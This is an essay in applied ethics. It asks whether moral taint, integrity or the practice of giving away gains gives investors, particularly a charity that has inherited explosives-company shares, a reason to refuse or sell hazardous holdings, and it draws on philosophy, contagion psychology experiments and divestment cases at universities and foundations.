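Philosophers disagree about what causes moral taint, and whether owning shares can cause it depends on who is right. Karl Jaspers, a German philosopher who wrote about his country's guilt just after the Second World War, distinguished criminal, political, moral and metaphysical guilt. Moral guilt concerns a person's own deeds, which her conscience judges. According to *What Is Guilt* in Philosophy Now, metaphysical guilt comes from breaching a solidarity that all human beings owe each other, whatever their family or nation. Olson (2008), in *Metaphysical Guilt*, compares its basis to Kant's moral law, because both rest on the idea of humanity. Owning shares is irrelevant to this kind of guilt. If the trustees owe solidarity to the people living beside the explosives, they owed it before the legacy arrived, and everyone without shares owes it too.

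Jaspers also felt co-responsible for what other Germans had done, although he admitted that the feeling was "even rationally refutable". This kind of taint comes from belonging to a group. A nation gives its members their language, their upbringing and many of their loyalties, whereas the charity's trustees have probably never met another shareholder and could leave the group within a day by selling their shares. Passive shareholding therefore seems too weak a form of membership to taint them in this way.

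May, in *Sharing Responsibility*, draws on Jaspers but puts more weight on choice. According to *There Should Not Be Shame in Sharing Responsibility*, a critique of the book, he wants people to develop a tendency to feel ashamed of themselves when they choose to associate with wrongdoers. Owning shares can count as such a choice, since nobody has to own any particular company. But May also thinks that responsibility lessens with distance from the act, and a small shareholder is far from it. The charity hasn't made this choice yet, but it will have once its trustees know what they own and have had a reasonable time to sell it.

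On the radio programme, May gave benefiting from a wrong as a second basis for responsibility. He imagined that one of the presenters had inherited a watch that the presenter's grandfather stole from May's grandfather. The charity's dividends are less clearly somebody else's property than the watch is, because the town's residents have so far lost only some of their safety, and the £1,000 was never theirs.

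The word "pollution" suggests something cruder. Appiah (1991) uses it in the title *Racism and Moral Pollution*, and *Feeling Responsible* groups him with May and Marina Oshana as philosophers who hold that other people's conduct can mar someone's moral record, personality or psyche. Taken literally, pollution needs only a connection, so a passive shareholding would be enough, and the charity would have been tainted from the day it received the shares. But it is hard to see where the taint would stop, since the charity uses its dividends to pay its nurses and its landlord. It is also unclear what has gone wrong with the charity's moral record, since it inherited some shares, found out what they were and sold them, which hardly counts against it.

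Oshana locates the damage in the person's own moral psychology. The taint disfigures her character, and she may acquire it by luck alone, for instance from her heritage. She should then feel ashamed and atone, even if she was neither careless nor ill-willed. A shareholding that nobody has noticed cannot damage anyone's character in this way. The legacy has not changed the trustees' characters, and the charity has no character apart from the habits of the people who run it. On this account, a shareholding could taint an owner whom it had changed. It might also taint one who bought it deliberately, since Oshana allows that people can be answerable for associations they enter voluntarily.

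Another philosopher, Cannon, describes how such a change might happen. Members of a group absorb stories that shrink the circle of people who count morally, so that they can uphold high standards among themselves while excusing harm to outsiders. On this account, the stories cause the taint, and the remedy is to retell the group's history, and one's own, more honestly. Shareholders could tell themselves that the residents knew about the explosives when they moved in, that the regulator would have acted if the danger were serious, or that somebody else would own the shares anyway. The last of these is true, which makes it more effective as an excuse. An investor who never thinks about the company will not absorb any of these stories. The charity's exposure to them begins when somebody proposes keeping the shares, and trustees who hold a stake for ten years and defend it at every annual meeting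 might absorb them all.

The choice of emotion affects how an investor responds. May and Oshana recommend shame, while *There Should Not Be Shame in Sharing Responsibility* argues for empathy and guilt, and *Feeling Responsible* for a form of regret that doesn't imply fault. This kind of regret seems the better guide for an owner with nothing to hide, because it prompts people to look into what happened and how they are connected to it, whereas ashamed people tend to withdraw from others. An ashamed trustee would probably sell quickly and say little, while a regretful one would first find out how dangerous the depot is and who else owns the company.

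### How much of this is complicity under another name

Mildenberger applies taint directly to shares. He calls an investment objectively tainted if the investor benefits from wrongdoing, enables it or is complicit in it. Whether it is also subjectively tainted depends on the investor's state of mind. He imagines a company that dumps nuclear waste in the sea and sorts its investors into four grades. Some want the waste in the sea. Some don't, but support the dumping because it raises their dividends. Others only foresee that their money will help, and the rest are unaware that it will. The charity's investment is objectively tainted, but the charity has an excuse because it belongs in the last grade.

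Mildenberger concedes that objective taint may be weak when buying a few shares has no effect on the company, and he thinks recklessness or negligence strengthens the case against an investor. Both points are sensible, but benefit, help and knowledge are elements of complicity, so they can't explain why a blameless owner would have anything to put right.

*Feeling Responsible* offers a better way to separate the two ideas. A cocaine buyer is more than an onlooker to the violence of the drug trade, because that violence is a predictable outcome of what he wants and does. An athlete who discovers that her teammates have been doping is merely affiliated with the cheating, even if they did it partly so that she could win. The charity resembles the athlete. A pension fund that buys into a hazardous venture for profit, knowing that the danger is part of its normal business, looks much more like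 the cocaine buyer. So taint by mere association applies mainly to owners who never chose a holding or couldn't have known what the company would do, a far smaller group than the investors who say they want clean portfolios.

### Sweaters, banknotes and contagion

A more hostile explanation is that the feeling of taint comes from a primitive fear of contagion and has no moral significance. In a chapter of *Imagining the Impossible* (2000), edited by Rosengren, Johnson and Harris, Carol Nemeroff and Paul Rozin review the evidence that educated Westerners believe in magical contagion, the idea that things that have touched stay connected. Anthropologists once thought that only traditional societies believed this. In a typical study, undergraduates imagine a sweater that was washed after somebody else wore it for an hour. They usually have a strong aversion to wearing it if that person was a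 convicted murderer, but they also have one if he had tuberculosis or had lost a leg. The people who most dislike the murderer's sweater tend to dislike the others most as well.

Touch puts people off more than ownership does. Participants rated how they would feel, from −100 to +100, about wearing a washed sweater connected to a person with AIDS. A sweater that the person had worn for a day but never owned scored much lower than one that the person had owned but never worn. Five minutes' wear was enough to put people off, and 92% of the aversion remained a year after the sweater was last worn.

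In another study, 36 people judged which treatments would make various sweaters wearable again. Washing helped a good deal if the previous wearer had been ill, but much less if the wearer had been evil. The best remedy for an evil person's sweater was contact with someone good, such as having Mother Teresa wear Hitler's sweater. Nemeroff and Rozin report that participants in these experiments often admit that their feelings are irrational but still don't want the sweater.

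Being reminded of Hitler and worrying about seeming to approve of him don't seem to fully explain why people avoid the sweater. Fedotova and Rozin (2018) tested both explanations in *Contamination, association, or social communication*. They asked 131 Americans whether they would rather hold an English dictionary that Hitler had owned and used or a new copy of *Mein Kampf*. *Mein Kampf* was the stronger reminder of Hitler for 69% of them, and the dictionary for 21%. If reminders were all that mattered, a clear majority should have preferred to hold the dictionary, but only 43% did, while 47% preferred *Mein Kampf*. In a separate experiment, people still preferred to wear gloves to handle a contaminated object even when they were handling it to destroy it, which would be hard to mistake for approval.

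Arber Tasimi and Susan Gelman looked for the same pattern with money in eight experiments with over 1,000 participants. In two of the main scenarios, described by Medical Xpress (2016), either the thief or someone who had found the stolen money offered it to the participant. In a third, the thief kept the stolen money in his pocket and offered the same sum in clean money from his desk. People wanted clean money from an innocent person most and stolen money from a thief least. According to Yale Daily News, they were more willing to accept the thief's clean money than stolen money from an innocent person, so their reluctance depended more on the money's history than on who offered it.

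Jennifer Stellar and Robb Willer studied a case closer to the charity's dividends, money from a company accused of misconduct. The Stanford Daily's *Study shows morality affects perception of money* (2013) describes their first experiment, in which 59 Berkeley students could fill in up to 70 raffle tickets for a $50 prize. One group heard that the retailer Target was sponsoring the prize. The other heard that Walmart was, and read about a 2005 lawsuit over its labour standards. The Walmart group filled in far fewer tickets and thought that the $50 would buy less. In the second experiment, 140 people learned that Walmart had funded their payment for some online tasks. Those who had just described a good deed of their own took the money without hesitation. In *The Corruption of Value*, Stellar and Willer explain that tainted money threatens people's view of themselves as moral.

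A critic can use these results to dismiss taint altogether. The feeling is triggered by touch, hardly varies with the amount of contact, and can be caused by a lost leg as well as by a murder. With money, it disappears when people remember having been kind. None of these factors bears on responsibility, so the feeling is no evidence that the charity's trustees are responsible for any wrong. It also protects poorly against temptation. One-year-olds prefer one cookie from a good puppet to two from an evil one, but *When tainted money should fund public goods* notes that a large enough offer of cookies or money can overcome the aversion. A larger stake in a hazardous company brings both more profit and more responsibility, so the aversion is likely to be overcome when responsibility is greatest.

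### What the debunking argument leaves standing

The argument weakens the case for taint as literal pollution, but it proves less about shares than it seems to. Much of the evidence on how long taint lasts and how much contact it takes involves a sick person's sweater, and caution about infection is sensible even when people take it too far. The preference for a thief's clean money is not obviously irrational either. Stolen banknotes belong to the victim, so anyone who knowingly accepts them is keeping another person's property, whoever hands them over.

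Owning shares also involves no physical contact. The charity's holding is an entry in a database, and the bidders in Bonnefon and colleagues' auctions never handled anything, yet they paid less for shares in companies that took money from charity. If the sense of taint depended only on physical contact, people shouldn't feel it about shares. *Contamination without contact* gives evidence that contagion can follow a person's intentions as well as touch, which is one way to rescue the contagion theory. But a theory that covers intentions is harder to dismiss as a mistake about germs, because intentions matter morally.

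People's reluctance can also be very sensitive to harm. Siegel, van der Plas and colleagues (2022), in *A computational account of how individuals resolve the dilemma of dirty money*, analysed the choices of 28 people who could earn more money by accepting more painful electric shocks, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. When the stranger would suffer, participants gave more weight to the shocks and less to the money, rather than being biased against the dirty money before they knew the terms, which is roughly how a responsible person would behave. However, the participants were choosing whether to hurt someone, so the experiment measured their aversion to doing harm and provides little evidence about aversion to merely being associated with it.

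Even a complete explanation of the feeling of taint would remove only one source of evidence for taint. Accounts of taint that don't rely on the feeling would be unaffected. Cannon's is the clearest example, because people who have absorbed their group's excuses may feel clean even if they are tainted.

One such version treats a holding as evidence of the owner's character. People do judge each other this way. In the experiments in *Moral contamination*, participants rated giving a penny to a homeless man as less good the more immoral the giver's past was, and a habit of sticking up a middle finger behind people's backs was enough to lower the rating. Someone who happily buys into the explosives company may well be callous, and it is reasonable to trust her less. But a holding is evidence of character only if the owner chose it, so the charity's holding is not. Even when a holding does show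 that its owner is callous, this gives her no reason to sell, because selling would leave her just as callous.

An investor might instead lose the standing to criticise. Suppose the charity campaigns for the depot's closure while collecting dividends from it. The criticism is no less true, but the company can fairly ask why the charity is taking its money. How much this matters depends on what the charity demands. A shareholder who calls on the company to move the explosives at its own expense is not being hypocritical, since she would bear some of that expense. But if she tells others that it is wrong to own the company and keeps her own shares, she has no good reply to the charge of hypocrisy. The charity can protect its standing by disclosing the holding when it discovers it and explaining what it will do next. The risk of losing standing is therefore a reason to refuse in advance only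 for investors who expect to criticise others for investing.

OUPblog's *Is it rational to condemn an artwork for an artist's personal immorality?* offers a related defence from the ethics of art. It argues that people who don't believe in contagion can still rationally leave a community of fans when the artist turns out to be a predator, because leaving shows concern for members who have suffered similar abuse. A private fan, who belongs to no such community, lacks this reason to give up the work. Most shareholders are like private fans, since they have nothing to do with one another. But if the charity ran a clinic in the town, its patients might reasonably feel hurt that it was profiting from the danger they live with, even if the sum was trivial.

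The most promising defence of taint is that owning a company gradually changes what its owner is willing to notice. The experiments that seem to debunk taint give this some support by showing how easily people can quiet the feeling. For Stellar and Willer's participants, recalling a good deed was enough. Siegel and colleagues found that people accepted dirty money more readily when it went to a good cause, and that observers thought this more praiseworthy than taking it for oneself. Chicago Booth's *‘Mental Money Laundering’ Lifts Constraints on Spending Morally Questionable Income* reports that people spend ill-gotten money more freely when its source is obscured. Nemeroff and Rozin similarly observe that most Americans cope with banknotes and doorknobs by never thinking about who touched them before. A charity does good deeds, spends its income on a good cause and mixes its dividends in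 one account, so its trustees are especially likely to stop noticing where the money comes from.

The evidence for this defence is still limited. The experiments were short and looked at accepting or spending money, and they didn't follow owners for years or measure what owners noticed about a company. Ownership could have the opposite effect, because shareholders are sent annual reports and voting papers, and an investor who sells may stop paying attention. The worry is more plausible when the owner depends on the income. A board that gets a third of its budget from one company has a strong motive not to look closely at it, whereas £1,000 a year is unlikely to corrupt anyone's judgment.

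### Refusing in advance or making amends

A reason to refuse to invest must apply before the investor owns anything. Taint that arrives by luck, as it does for Martha and in Oshana's cases of heritage, can't provide such a reason, because nobody chose the connection. It can only call for amends afterwards, and the most useful part of those amends doesn't depend on taint. The charity received £1,000 from a business that endangered the town's residents without their agreement. Passing the money to them, perhaps through the local fire service, would address that directly, and would be decent even if the trustees didn't feel tainted. Spending it on an unrelated good cause might make the trustees feel just as clean, as it seems to have done for Siegel and colleagues' participants, but it wouldn't help the people at risk. The £40,000, by contrast, came from the supporter, and the charity can sell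 the shares and keep the proceeds without owing them to anyone.

If moral taint were literal pollution, it would give a reason to refuse an investment in advance, as disease gives a reason to keep away, but the contagion experiments give little reason to believe in it. It would also be almost impossible to avoid. Cahn (2024), in *On Divestiture*, suggests that universities could hold government bonds, commodities and options, which imply nothing about the morals of any particular company. This would avoid many arguments, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who feared pollution, because governments fight wars and commodities come from mines that can be unsafe.

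May's account does give a reason to refuse in advance, because it condemns associations that people choose. For a shareholder, though, the chosen association is knowingly remaining an owner, which already supports the charge of complicity. Shame might make an investor take that connection more seriously, but treating taint as a further reason would count the same fact twice.

Cannon's account provides an independent reason if owners do come to believe the excuses made for their companies. People who have absorbed an excuse no longer recognise it as one, so owners have to decide beforehand rather than wait to notice the damage and then sell. They could, for example, adopt a rule against holding any company whose normal business endangers the public. The case for such a rule grows with the size of the holding, how long the owner expects to keep it and how much she relies on the income. It is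 very weak for a saver who doesn't know what her pension scheme owns. The explosives shares provide too little of the charity's income to require an immediate sale on this ground. Its trustees could reasonably keep them for a few months while they looked for other shareholders willing to press for moving the depot, provided they set a date for selling before hearing the company's explanations.

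## Integrity: refusing because of what one stands for

Some people refuse to take part in a business because it goes against what they have spent their lives on, whether or not taking part would make them guilty or taint them. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife's job supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will go on without George, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who would probably push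 the research along faster.

Utilitarians hold that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness overall. They would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong, though he says utilitarians would find it obvious.

### What Williams concluded, and what he didn't

Williams paired George with Jim, a traveller who wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, picked at random, to discourage protest. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the captain will free the other nineteen, but if he refuses, all twenty will die. The villagers are begging him to accept. Williams thought the utilitarian answer, that Jim should shoot, was probably right in this case.

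Williams objected that utilitarians leave out considerations that anyone in George's or Jim's position should take seriously, even when the utilitarian answer is correct. He did not conclude that people may always refuse to do what they abhor, and he said that his arguments did not in themselves settle either dilemma.

Williams's account of integrity draws on the idea that each person is specially responsible for what he himself does, rather than for what other people do. Utilitarians hold people just as responsible for whatever they could have prevented. Williams allowed that if Jim refuses, he is in some sense responsible for the twenty deaths. But Jim doesn't make the soldiers shoot. They have intentions of their own, and a captain who told Jim "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying. Williams based this distinction on whether a result came from Jim's own projects or from somebody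 else's. He thought the difference between acting and standing by was too unclear to rely on much in hard cases.

Williams also argued that some of a person's aims should not be weighed like preferences. Someone who prefers tea can reasonably drink coffee if that suits everyone else. But people also have what he called commitments, for instance to a cause, a person or an institution, around which they may build their lives. A utilitarian will count the satisfaction George gets from opposing chemical weapons, find that other people's interests outweigh it, and expect him to set his commitment aside. Williams thought it absurd to demand this merely because other people's plans had made the sum come out that way. The demand would cut George off from the convictions behind his actions, which Williams called an attack on his integrity in the most literal sense. The argument doesn't depend on how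 miserable George would be in the laboratory. A utilitarian could add his misery to the sum, and in a case like Jim's, one man's bad feelings would barely affect the total.

It is not obvious what George is committed to, though. If he simply wants there to be less weapons research, taking the job seems to serve that aim, because his rival would do more of it. The job conflicts with his commitment only if the commitment includes not working on such weapons himself. That is a natural reading, since people don't usually devote their working lives to something they oppose. But on that reading, the case supports refusal only for people whose commitments cover their own conduct as well as the state of the world. The fact that someone acts with integrity also doesn't show that their commitment is worth having, since a chemist devoted to making nerve gas would show integrity by refusing any job outside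 a weapons laboratory.

### From the laboratory to the portfolio

George would spend his days helping to develop weapons. Someone who buys existing shares in the company that runs the laboratory does no work for it, and none of her money reaches it. Williams's point about special responsibility therefore seems to favour a shareholder who keeps her shares. The chemists and directors do the research, and she can say she is responsible only for her own acts of buying shares and collecting dividends. The point counts against her only if the directors act partly on her behalf, as Langtry argued. She is then doing something by remaining an owner, though much less than George would be doing.

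The point about commitments carries over better. If a surgeon who has operated on lung cancer for thirty years bought the tobacco shares her adviser suggested, she would earn more if more people smoked. Even if she never acted on that interest, she would have a financial interest in the failure of her life's work, and it would be strange to dismiss this because somebody else would otherwise own the shares. Most investors have no such conflict. An accountant who mildly disapproves of smoking has a preference, and there is nothing wrong with weighing it against a better return.

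If George refused, his family would lose a salary they badly need, whereas the surgeon would give up one investment among thousands. This makes her reason easier to act on but weakens Williams's argument in her case, because he was objecting to a demand that would take over George's life. A utilitarian who asks the surgeon to hold a few shares, perhaps so that she can give the profits away, asks very little of her. The investor who most resembles George leads a private funding round, joins the board, recruits staff and finds customers. If that investor opposes what the company makes, George's case applies to her almost unchanged.

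### What integrity could mean for an institution

A university has a purpose, even though its trustees come and go and it has no feelings or convictions apart from those of its members. A person can have integrity without an overall purpose if she keeps to her principles, but an institution needs a shared one. Hundreds of people may act in its name, and without a shared purpose they would soon work against each other. An institution has integrity if the people who run its parts reliably serve its purpose and keep its commitments.

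How much reason an institution has to refuse an investment then depends on its purpose. A cancer charity has a reason to avoid tobacco shares because it exists to prevent the harm that cigarettes cause. A church that preaches against gambling has a reason to avoid casino shares even if it runs no programme for gamblers, because teaching people how to live is part of its purpose. A pension fund exists to pay pensions, so unless it has taken on some other commitment, shares in a hazardous venture may offend its trustees' convictions without conflicting with its purpose. A trustee who can't bear to oversee the holding could resign, but she shouldn't use the members' money to protect her own integrity.

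Universities are a harder case, as a debate at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania showed. In The Phoenix's *Philosophy Professors Discuss Morality of Divestment* (2015), Krista Thomason set out the argument that if a college is supposed to embody socially aware, progressive values, it should act on them by selling its fossil fuel shares. She also gave the objection that a college may not be the sort of institution that should make policy. Her colleague Hans Oberdiek replied that Swarthmore had several core values, and that the most important was giving students an excellent education. He said the college could encourage students to change society without trying to change it as an institution.

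Oberdiek also insisted that a college that appeals to integrity must "live by all the implications". Everyone at Swarthmore used fossil fuels every day, so he thought only people prepared to live off the grid could claim clean hands. He wanted the college to spend more of its endowment on solar panels and geothermal heating instead. Drew Faust, then Harvard's president, made a similar point about inconsistency in the university's 2013 *Fossil Fuel Divestment Statement*.

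This objection is weaker than it looks. A college in a cold climate has to heat its buildings, but it doesn't have to invest in an oil company, and people can hold a commitment sincerely without following it to every conclusion. The objection does succeed against an institution that gives up only what it won't miss, but not against a cancer charity, which can do without tobacco altogether.

### Keeping the money apart from the mission

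The Gates Foundation has faced the best-known accusation that an endowment was working against its own mission. According to The Nation's *How the Gates Foundation’s Investments Are Undermining Its Own Good Works*, the foundation gave $218 million to prevent polio and measles in places like the Niger Delta, while it had $423 million in oil companies whose pollution there was deadly. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because the foundation gave away the $218 million but still owned the $423 million in investments and could sell them. If it bought the shares from other investors, the money didn't pay for any drilling, and selling them would probably not have made the delta any cleaner. The figures show that the foundation was paying to protect people's health while earning money from companies that damaged it, but they don't show that the investments undermined its work.

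Many foundations have their money managers ignore the mission and seek the best return for the risk, which leaves as much as possible to spend on good works. Roth Tran (2015), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, calls this a "firewall". Its supporters often doubt that selling shares in companies they object to achieves anything, and think that lower returns, less diversification and extra paperwork outweigh any benefit. Roth Tran suggests going further and holding extra shares in the companies a foundation opposes, as a hedge. A foundation with a firewall can still have integrity. If its purpose is to vaccinate children and its endowment exists only to pay for vaccines, seeking the highest return is one way to be faithful to that purpose.

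The Gates Foundation defended itself along these lines in *Our Investments* (2007). It said that its expertise lay in problems such as malaria, extreme poverty and failing schools, and that judging companies' lending policies or environmental records would distract it. It asked whether a company should fail the test if 1% of its output went into cigarette packaging, and added that few people would notice if it sold a tiny stake to another investor. But the foundation also refused to own companies whose profits were "centrally tied" to activity that Bill and Melinda Gates found egregious, so it held no tobacco shares. It admitted that this had probably not affected the tobacco companies. Even a firm defender of the firewall therefore made an exception, without expecting to change anything. The exception resembles Budolfson's test of whether a harm is essential to a business. It also answers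 the question about packaging, since a box-maker could lose 1% of its sales and remain much the same company.

The Gates Foundation had already split into two bodies in 2006, a trust that holds the endowment and a foundation that runs the programmes. Apart from Bill Gates, the foundation's board and staff have no influence over the investments and can see only what the law requires the trust to publish. But Gates is the trustee of the endowment and also sits on the foundation's board. The split keeps health experts from being distracted by the stock market, but it doesn't remove the conflict for Gates, who is responsible for both bodies.

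Harvard has argued on both sides. Faust called the endowment "a resource, not an instrument to impel social or political change", and noted that it paid for more than a third of the university's spending. Yet Harvard had finished selling its tobacco shares in 1990. By Harvard's account (2024), it wrote to the companies in 1988 about how they sold cigarettes in developing countries. Some didn't provide the information it wanted, while others had decided not to follow the World Health Organization's marketing code or disputed the evidence that tobacco causes disease. Harvard concluded that it could not influence them as a shareholder, and it also wished "not to be associated as a shareholder" with products that create a substantial and unjustified risk to health. Faust defended only a "strong presumption" against selling for reasons unconnected with the endowment's finances or Harvard's academic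 goals, so her position leaves room for this exception. Harvard could also have given a reason closer to its own purpose, that companies disputing sound medical evidence work against the aims of a medical school.

In *University Trustees Should Say No to Divestment*, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2026) recommend that universities adopt a policy of never selling investments on ethical grounds. They think a university exists to be a forum for open inquiry, and report that at least 41 major institutions have recently embraced neutrality on public questions. In their view, a university that sells shares for ethical reasons is taking an official position, and few activities clearly conflict with a purpose as broad as research and education. They found that some universities list slavery or child labour as grounds for selling, but could not identify any that had sold on those grounds. If they are right,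 a university with integrity should usually stay invested. Their argument is persuasive about most political controversies, but a university can host every side of a debate and still object to a company that misleads the public about research. The argument also doesn't apply to churches and campaigning charities, many of which exist to take sides.

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff point out that the risk to a university's reputation is lowest for an index fund, in which the university doesn't choose the companies, and highest for assets that it owns and controls itself. Harvard, for example, received a good deal of bad publicity for directly owning forest land in Brazil. The same ranking makes sense for integrity. An institution that buys an index fund has decided to own the market, whereas one that controls a private company is more or less in that company's business.

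### Whether wanting clean hands is self-indulgent

Critics of this kind of refusal say the refuser cares more about her own purity than about anyone the company might hurt. Williams examined the charge in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, where he borrowed Jonathan Glover's phrase for it, "a possessive attitude towards his own virtue". He considered only cases in which refusing would make things worse. He called it a "cop-out" to claim, as a general defence, that the distasteful act might not do any good.

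On Williams's analysis, the charge of self-indulgence is about motive. Someone who gets himself killed doing what he takes to be his duty, to no overall good, may be foolish but isn't self-indulgent. A utilitarian who abandons someone dependent on him for the general good can be self-indulgent, if he cares mainly about seeing himself as a virtuous utilitarian. A generous man thinks about what somebody needs, while a self-indulgent one thinks about his own generosity and enjoys the thought of having expressed it. Williams compared a man who acts out of love for Isolde with one who wants to see himself as a great Tristan.

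Williams defended integrity against the charge of self-indulgence by arguing that it isn't a motive. If it were, it could only be a concern with oneself. People with integrity act on whatever they care about most deeply, and have the courage and self-control to do so. When George turns down the job, he should be thinking about chemical weapons, not himself. The thought "not through me" can come from different motives. The person who has it may simply fear pollution, which can invite an accusation of cowardice, or she may be refusing to let other people dictate what she does by threats or example.

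An investor who avoids shares because she fears contagion is therefore open to the charge. So, perhaps, are some of the Dutch investors in Heeb and colleagues' experiment, whose willingness to pay correlated with how good the choice made them feel. Williams admitted that it is hard to tell the motives apart, even in oneself, but trustees can at least notice what they talk about. If a cancer charity's board discusses patients and what cigarette companies do to them, it is probably acting on the charity's commitment. If it mostly discusses what sort of charity it wants to feel it runs, it should be suspicious of its own reasons, even if selling the shares would be right.

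Williams thought that making a sacrifice oneself was some evidence against self-indulgence, though people can admire themselves for their sacrifices. Institutional investors can rarely offer this evidence. Oberdiek observed that if Swarthmore lost money by selling, nobody then at the college would suffer the slightest inconvenience, but a student who would not be born for another twenty years might get less financial aid. Trustees who feel noble about a sacrifice should therefore check who would bear it. Oberdiek did not think that such losses always ruled out selling, and he had urged the college to sell over apartheid, when people assumed that it might lose money.

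### When other people's interests come first

A person can be free of self-indulgence and still be wrong to refuse. Jim might be thinking only of the man he would have to shoot, and nineteen others would still die because he refused. Williams gave no formula for when the stakes for others override a commitment. He suggested asking how far an objection to killing people is really an objection to their being killed, and how much it matters that the people at risk are present. Other differences between Jim's case and George's also help. By shooting, Jim would save nineteen people, the man he shot would have died anyway, and the people his scruples are supposed to protect want him to do it. If George took the job, he would earn a salary and might slow some research.

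An investor can occasionally be in Jim's position. Suppose a health charity owns 4% of a chemicals company, and its votes will decide whether the company moves a dangerous plant away from a town. If the charity sells before the vote, it will keep its hands clean but leave the residents in danger. Its commitment is to people's health, and waiting to sell would not betray that. It should keep the shares, vote for the move and then decide whether to sell.

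A pension fund that owns 0.3% of a company will rarely have a deciding vote, so it usually can't protect anyone by keeping its shares. Critics object that selling changes almost nothing, but for the same reason it harms hardly anyone. The people most likely to lose are those who would have benefited from the returns. If a $50 billion endowment gives up one basis point of annual return, it loses $5 million a year, which could pay for many scholarships.

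Schanzenbach and Sitkoff imagine a university that agrees to sell its investments in one country and then refuses to sell those in another because the cost is too high. It would in effect be announcing, "We have values, but those values have a price." They mean this as a criticism, and a board does look bad if it drops its principles whenever it could earn a better return. But any commitment that a person would give up to spare others enough suffering has a price in this sense, including Jim's. A vaccine charity that cut its programmes by half to avoid tobacco shares would have forgotten why it objected to tobacco. It could reasonably accept a small loss of income, but its trustees should first estimate how many fewer vaccinations it could provide.

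## Investing for profit and using the money for good

If the returns on tobacco shares pay for vaccinations, a vaccine charity might do more good by buying extra tobacco shares than by refusing them. It could invest for the highest return and give away the gains, or favour companies that do well when its own work is most needed. A charity committed to keeping its hands clean would have to reject both policies.

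### Keeping the shares and giving away the gains

Sandberg defended the first policy in his 2008 thesis, *The ethics of investing*. He thought that refusing to hold unacceptable companies was too rigid, because it often rests on absolute rules, and too ineffective, because one individual controls so little of the market. He was just as doubtful about engagement. He defended more radical alternatives, including making as much money as possible and donating it to worthwhile charities. This would mean giving up the luxury of investment returns, which he thought mattered less than the needs of the people charity could help.

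Theo Vermaelen, a finance professor, proposed a practical version in INSEAD Knowledge's *Doing Good by Investing in Sin*. A fund manager would buy whatever looked most profitable and report each quarter how much of the profit came from sinful companies. A running "sin balance sheet" would total these profits, less any losses, so that investors could give that amount to a good cause. Vermaelen imagines someone with $5,000 invested, through a fund, in the gun maker Smith & Wesson in January 2012. The share price rose from $4.50 to $24, a profit of about $21,650, which the investor could give to a group that lobbies against the National Rifle Association. But the investor could probably have earned something elsewhere and given that away instead, so only the difference between the two profits counts in favour of holding the gun maker.

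Suppose a donor has $10 million to invest. Shares in a hazardous company return 10% a year, and the best alternative returns 6%. If the donor gives away each year's gains, the hazardous shares provide $1 million a year for charity and the alternative provides $600,000, so refusing the shares costs charity $400,000 a year. If the donor instead reinvests the gains for ten years, the hazardous shares grow to $25.9 million and the alternative to $17.9 million, a difference of $8 million.

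If only results matter, the donor should keep the shares whenever the extra money would do more good than selling them. Suppose a charity can save a life for every $5,000, so $400,000 saves 80. If the company runs an explosives depot with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills 500 people, the depot causes half a death a year on average. Even if selling the shares somehow closed it, the gift would save far more lives. But a company with the same chance of killing everyone on Earth would cause about eight million deaths a year on average. A sale that reduced this risk by one part in 100,000 would save as many lives as the gift. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so for the worst hazards the calculation may have no clear answer.

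For ordinary hazards, a donor who refuses must think that avoiding the connection matters more than 80 lives a year. If the four extra points of return were reliable, this view would be hard to defend against the charge of self-indulgence. If the two investments have the same expected return, though, the replacement provides just as much for charity. The donor then has no charitable reason to keep the hazardous shares, and even a weak reason to refuse them would be enough.

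Four points is a lot to expect. On Berk and van Binsbergen's baseline estimate, the effect of moral refusal would be worth only $440 a year on $10 million, or $10,600 if a third of all investors refused. Columbia Business School's *Does Divesting Sin Stocks Really Hurt Targeted Companies?* reports that researchers found no difference in valuation between sin stocks and other shares after controlling for the companies' underlying finances, although sin companies paid more for new debt.

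A four-point premium would therefore probably be a reward for risk, and the donor might lose money instead. *Most donors get risk wrong*, a 2026 post, points out that many holders of AI shares insist on rigorously tested charities while keeping their own wealth in a single stock. Semiconductor and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in value in July 2026.

If moral refusal did produce the premium, Moisson's model implies that a donor who earned a large premium on shares that other investors had shunned would probably be undoing some of the effect of those investors' refusal.

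### What the gift removes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Money and Finance* distinguishes three ideas behind the claim that an investment is morally tainted. It may be wrong to profit from other people's wrongdoing, to harm people or help others to harm them, or to lend wrongdoing moral support. Giving away the gains answers only the objection to profiting.

The Business Ethics Blog discussed a similar problem when pop stars had taken money to sing for the family of the Libyan dictator Muammar Qaddafi. If the money made this wrong, donating it to charity would absolve the singers, questions of timing aside, and singing for free would have been fine. But if entertaining a dictator's family was itself wrong, a singer who gives away the fee has still done something wrong.

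A shareholder who gives away her dividends is in much the same position. She no longer benefits if she gives away all her gains, not only the extra four points. But the directors still run the company partly for her, so she is still complicit if she understands the danger and keeps her shares. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, compared refusing to own shares in the tobacco company Altria with refusing to bet on the Indianapolis Colts because they are annoying. It argued that buying shares entitles the buyer to part of the profits but doesn't add to them. GiveWell is right about the money, but shareholders differ from people who bet on the Colts because the company is run partly on their behalf.

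Profiting from a wrong is not obviously objectionable in itself. *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* points out that the people most opposed to an injustice sometimes gain the most from it. When a president with unjust aims takes office, for example, the news organisations that oppose him most fiercely may attract the most new readers and advertising. It would be odd to blame them for benefiting. Unlike them, an investor chooses to tie herself to the wrongdoer in order to profit, and she has still made that choice even if she gives the profit away.

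The same limit applies to arguments for taking a well-paid job to donate. MacAskill (2014) argues that this is typically better than working for a charity, but the more modest of his two claims covers only "morally innocuous" careers, meaning those with no strong non-consequentialist reason against them. If extended to shares, that claim would cover only innocuous investments, so it can't be used to show that owning shares in a hazardous company is innocuous.

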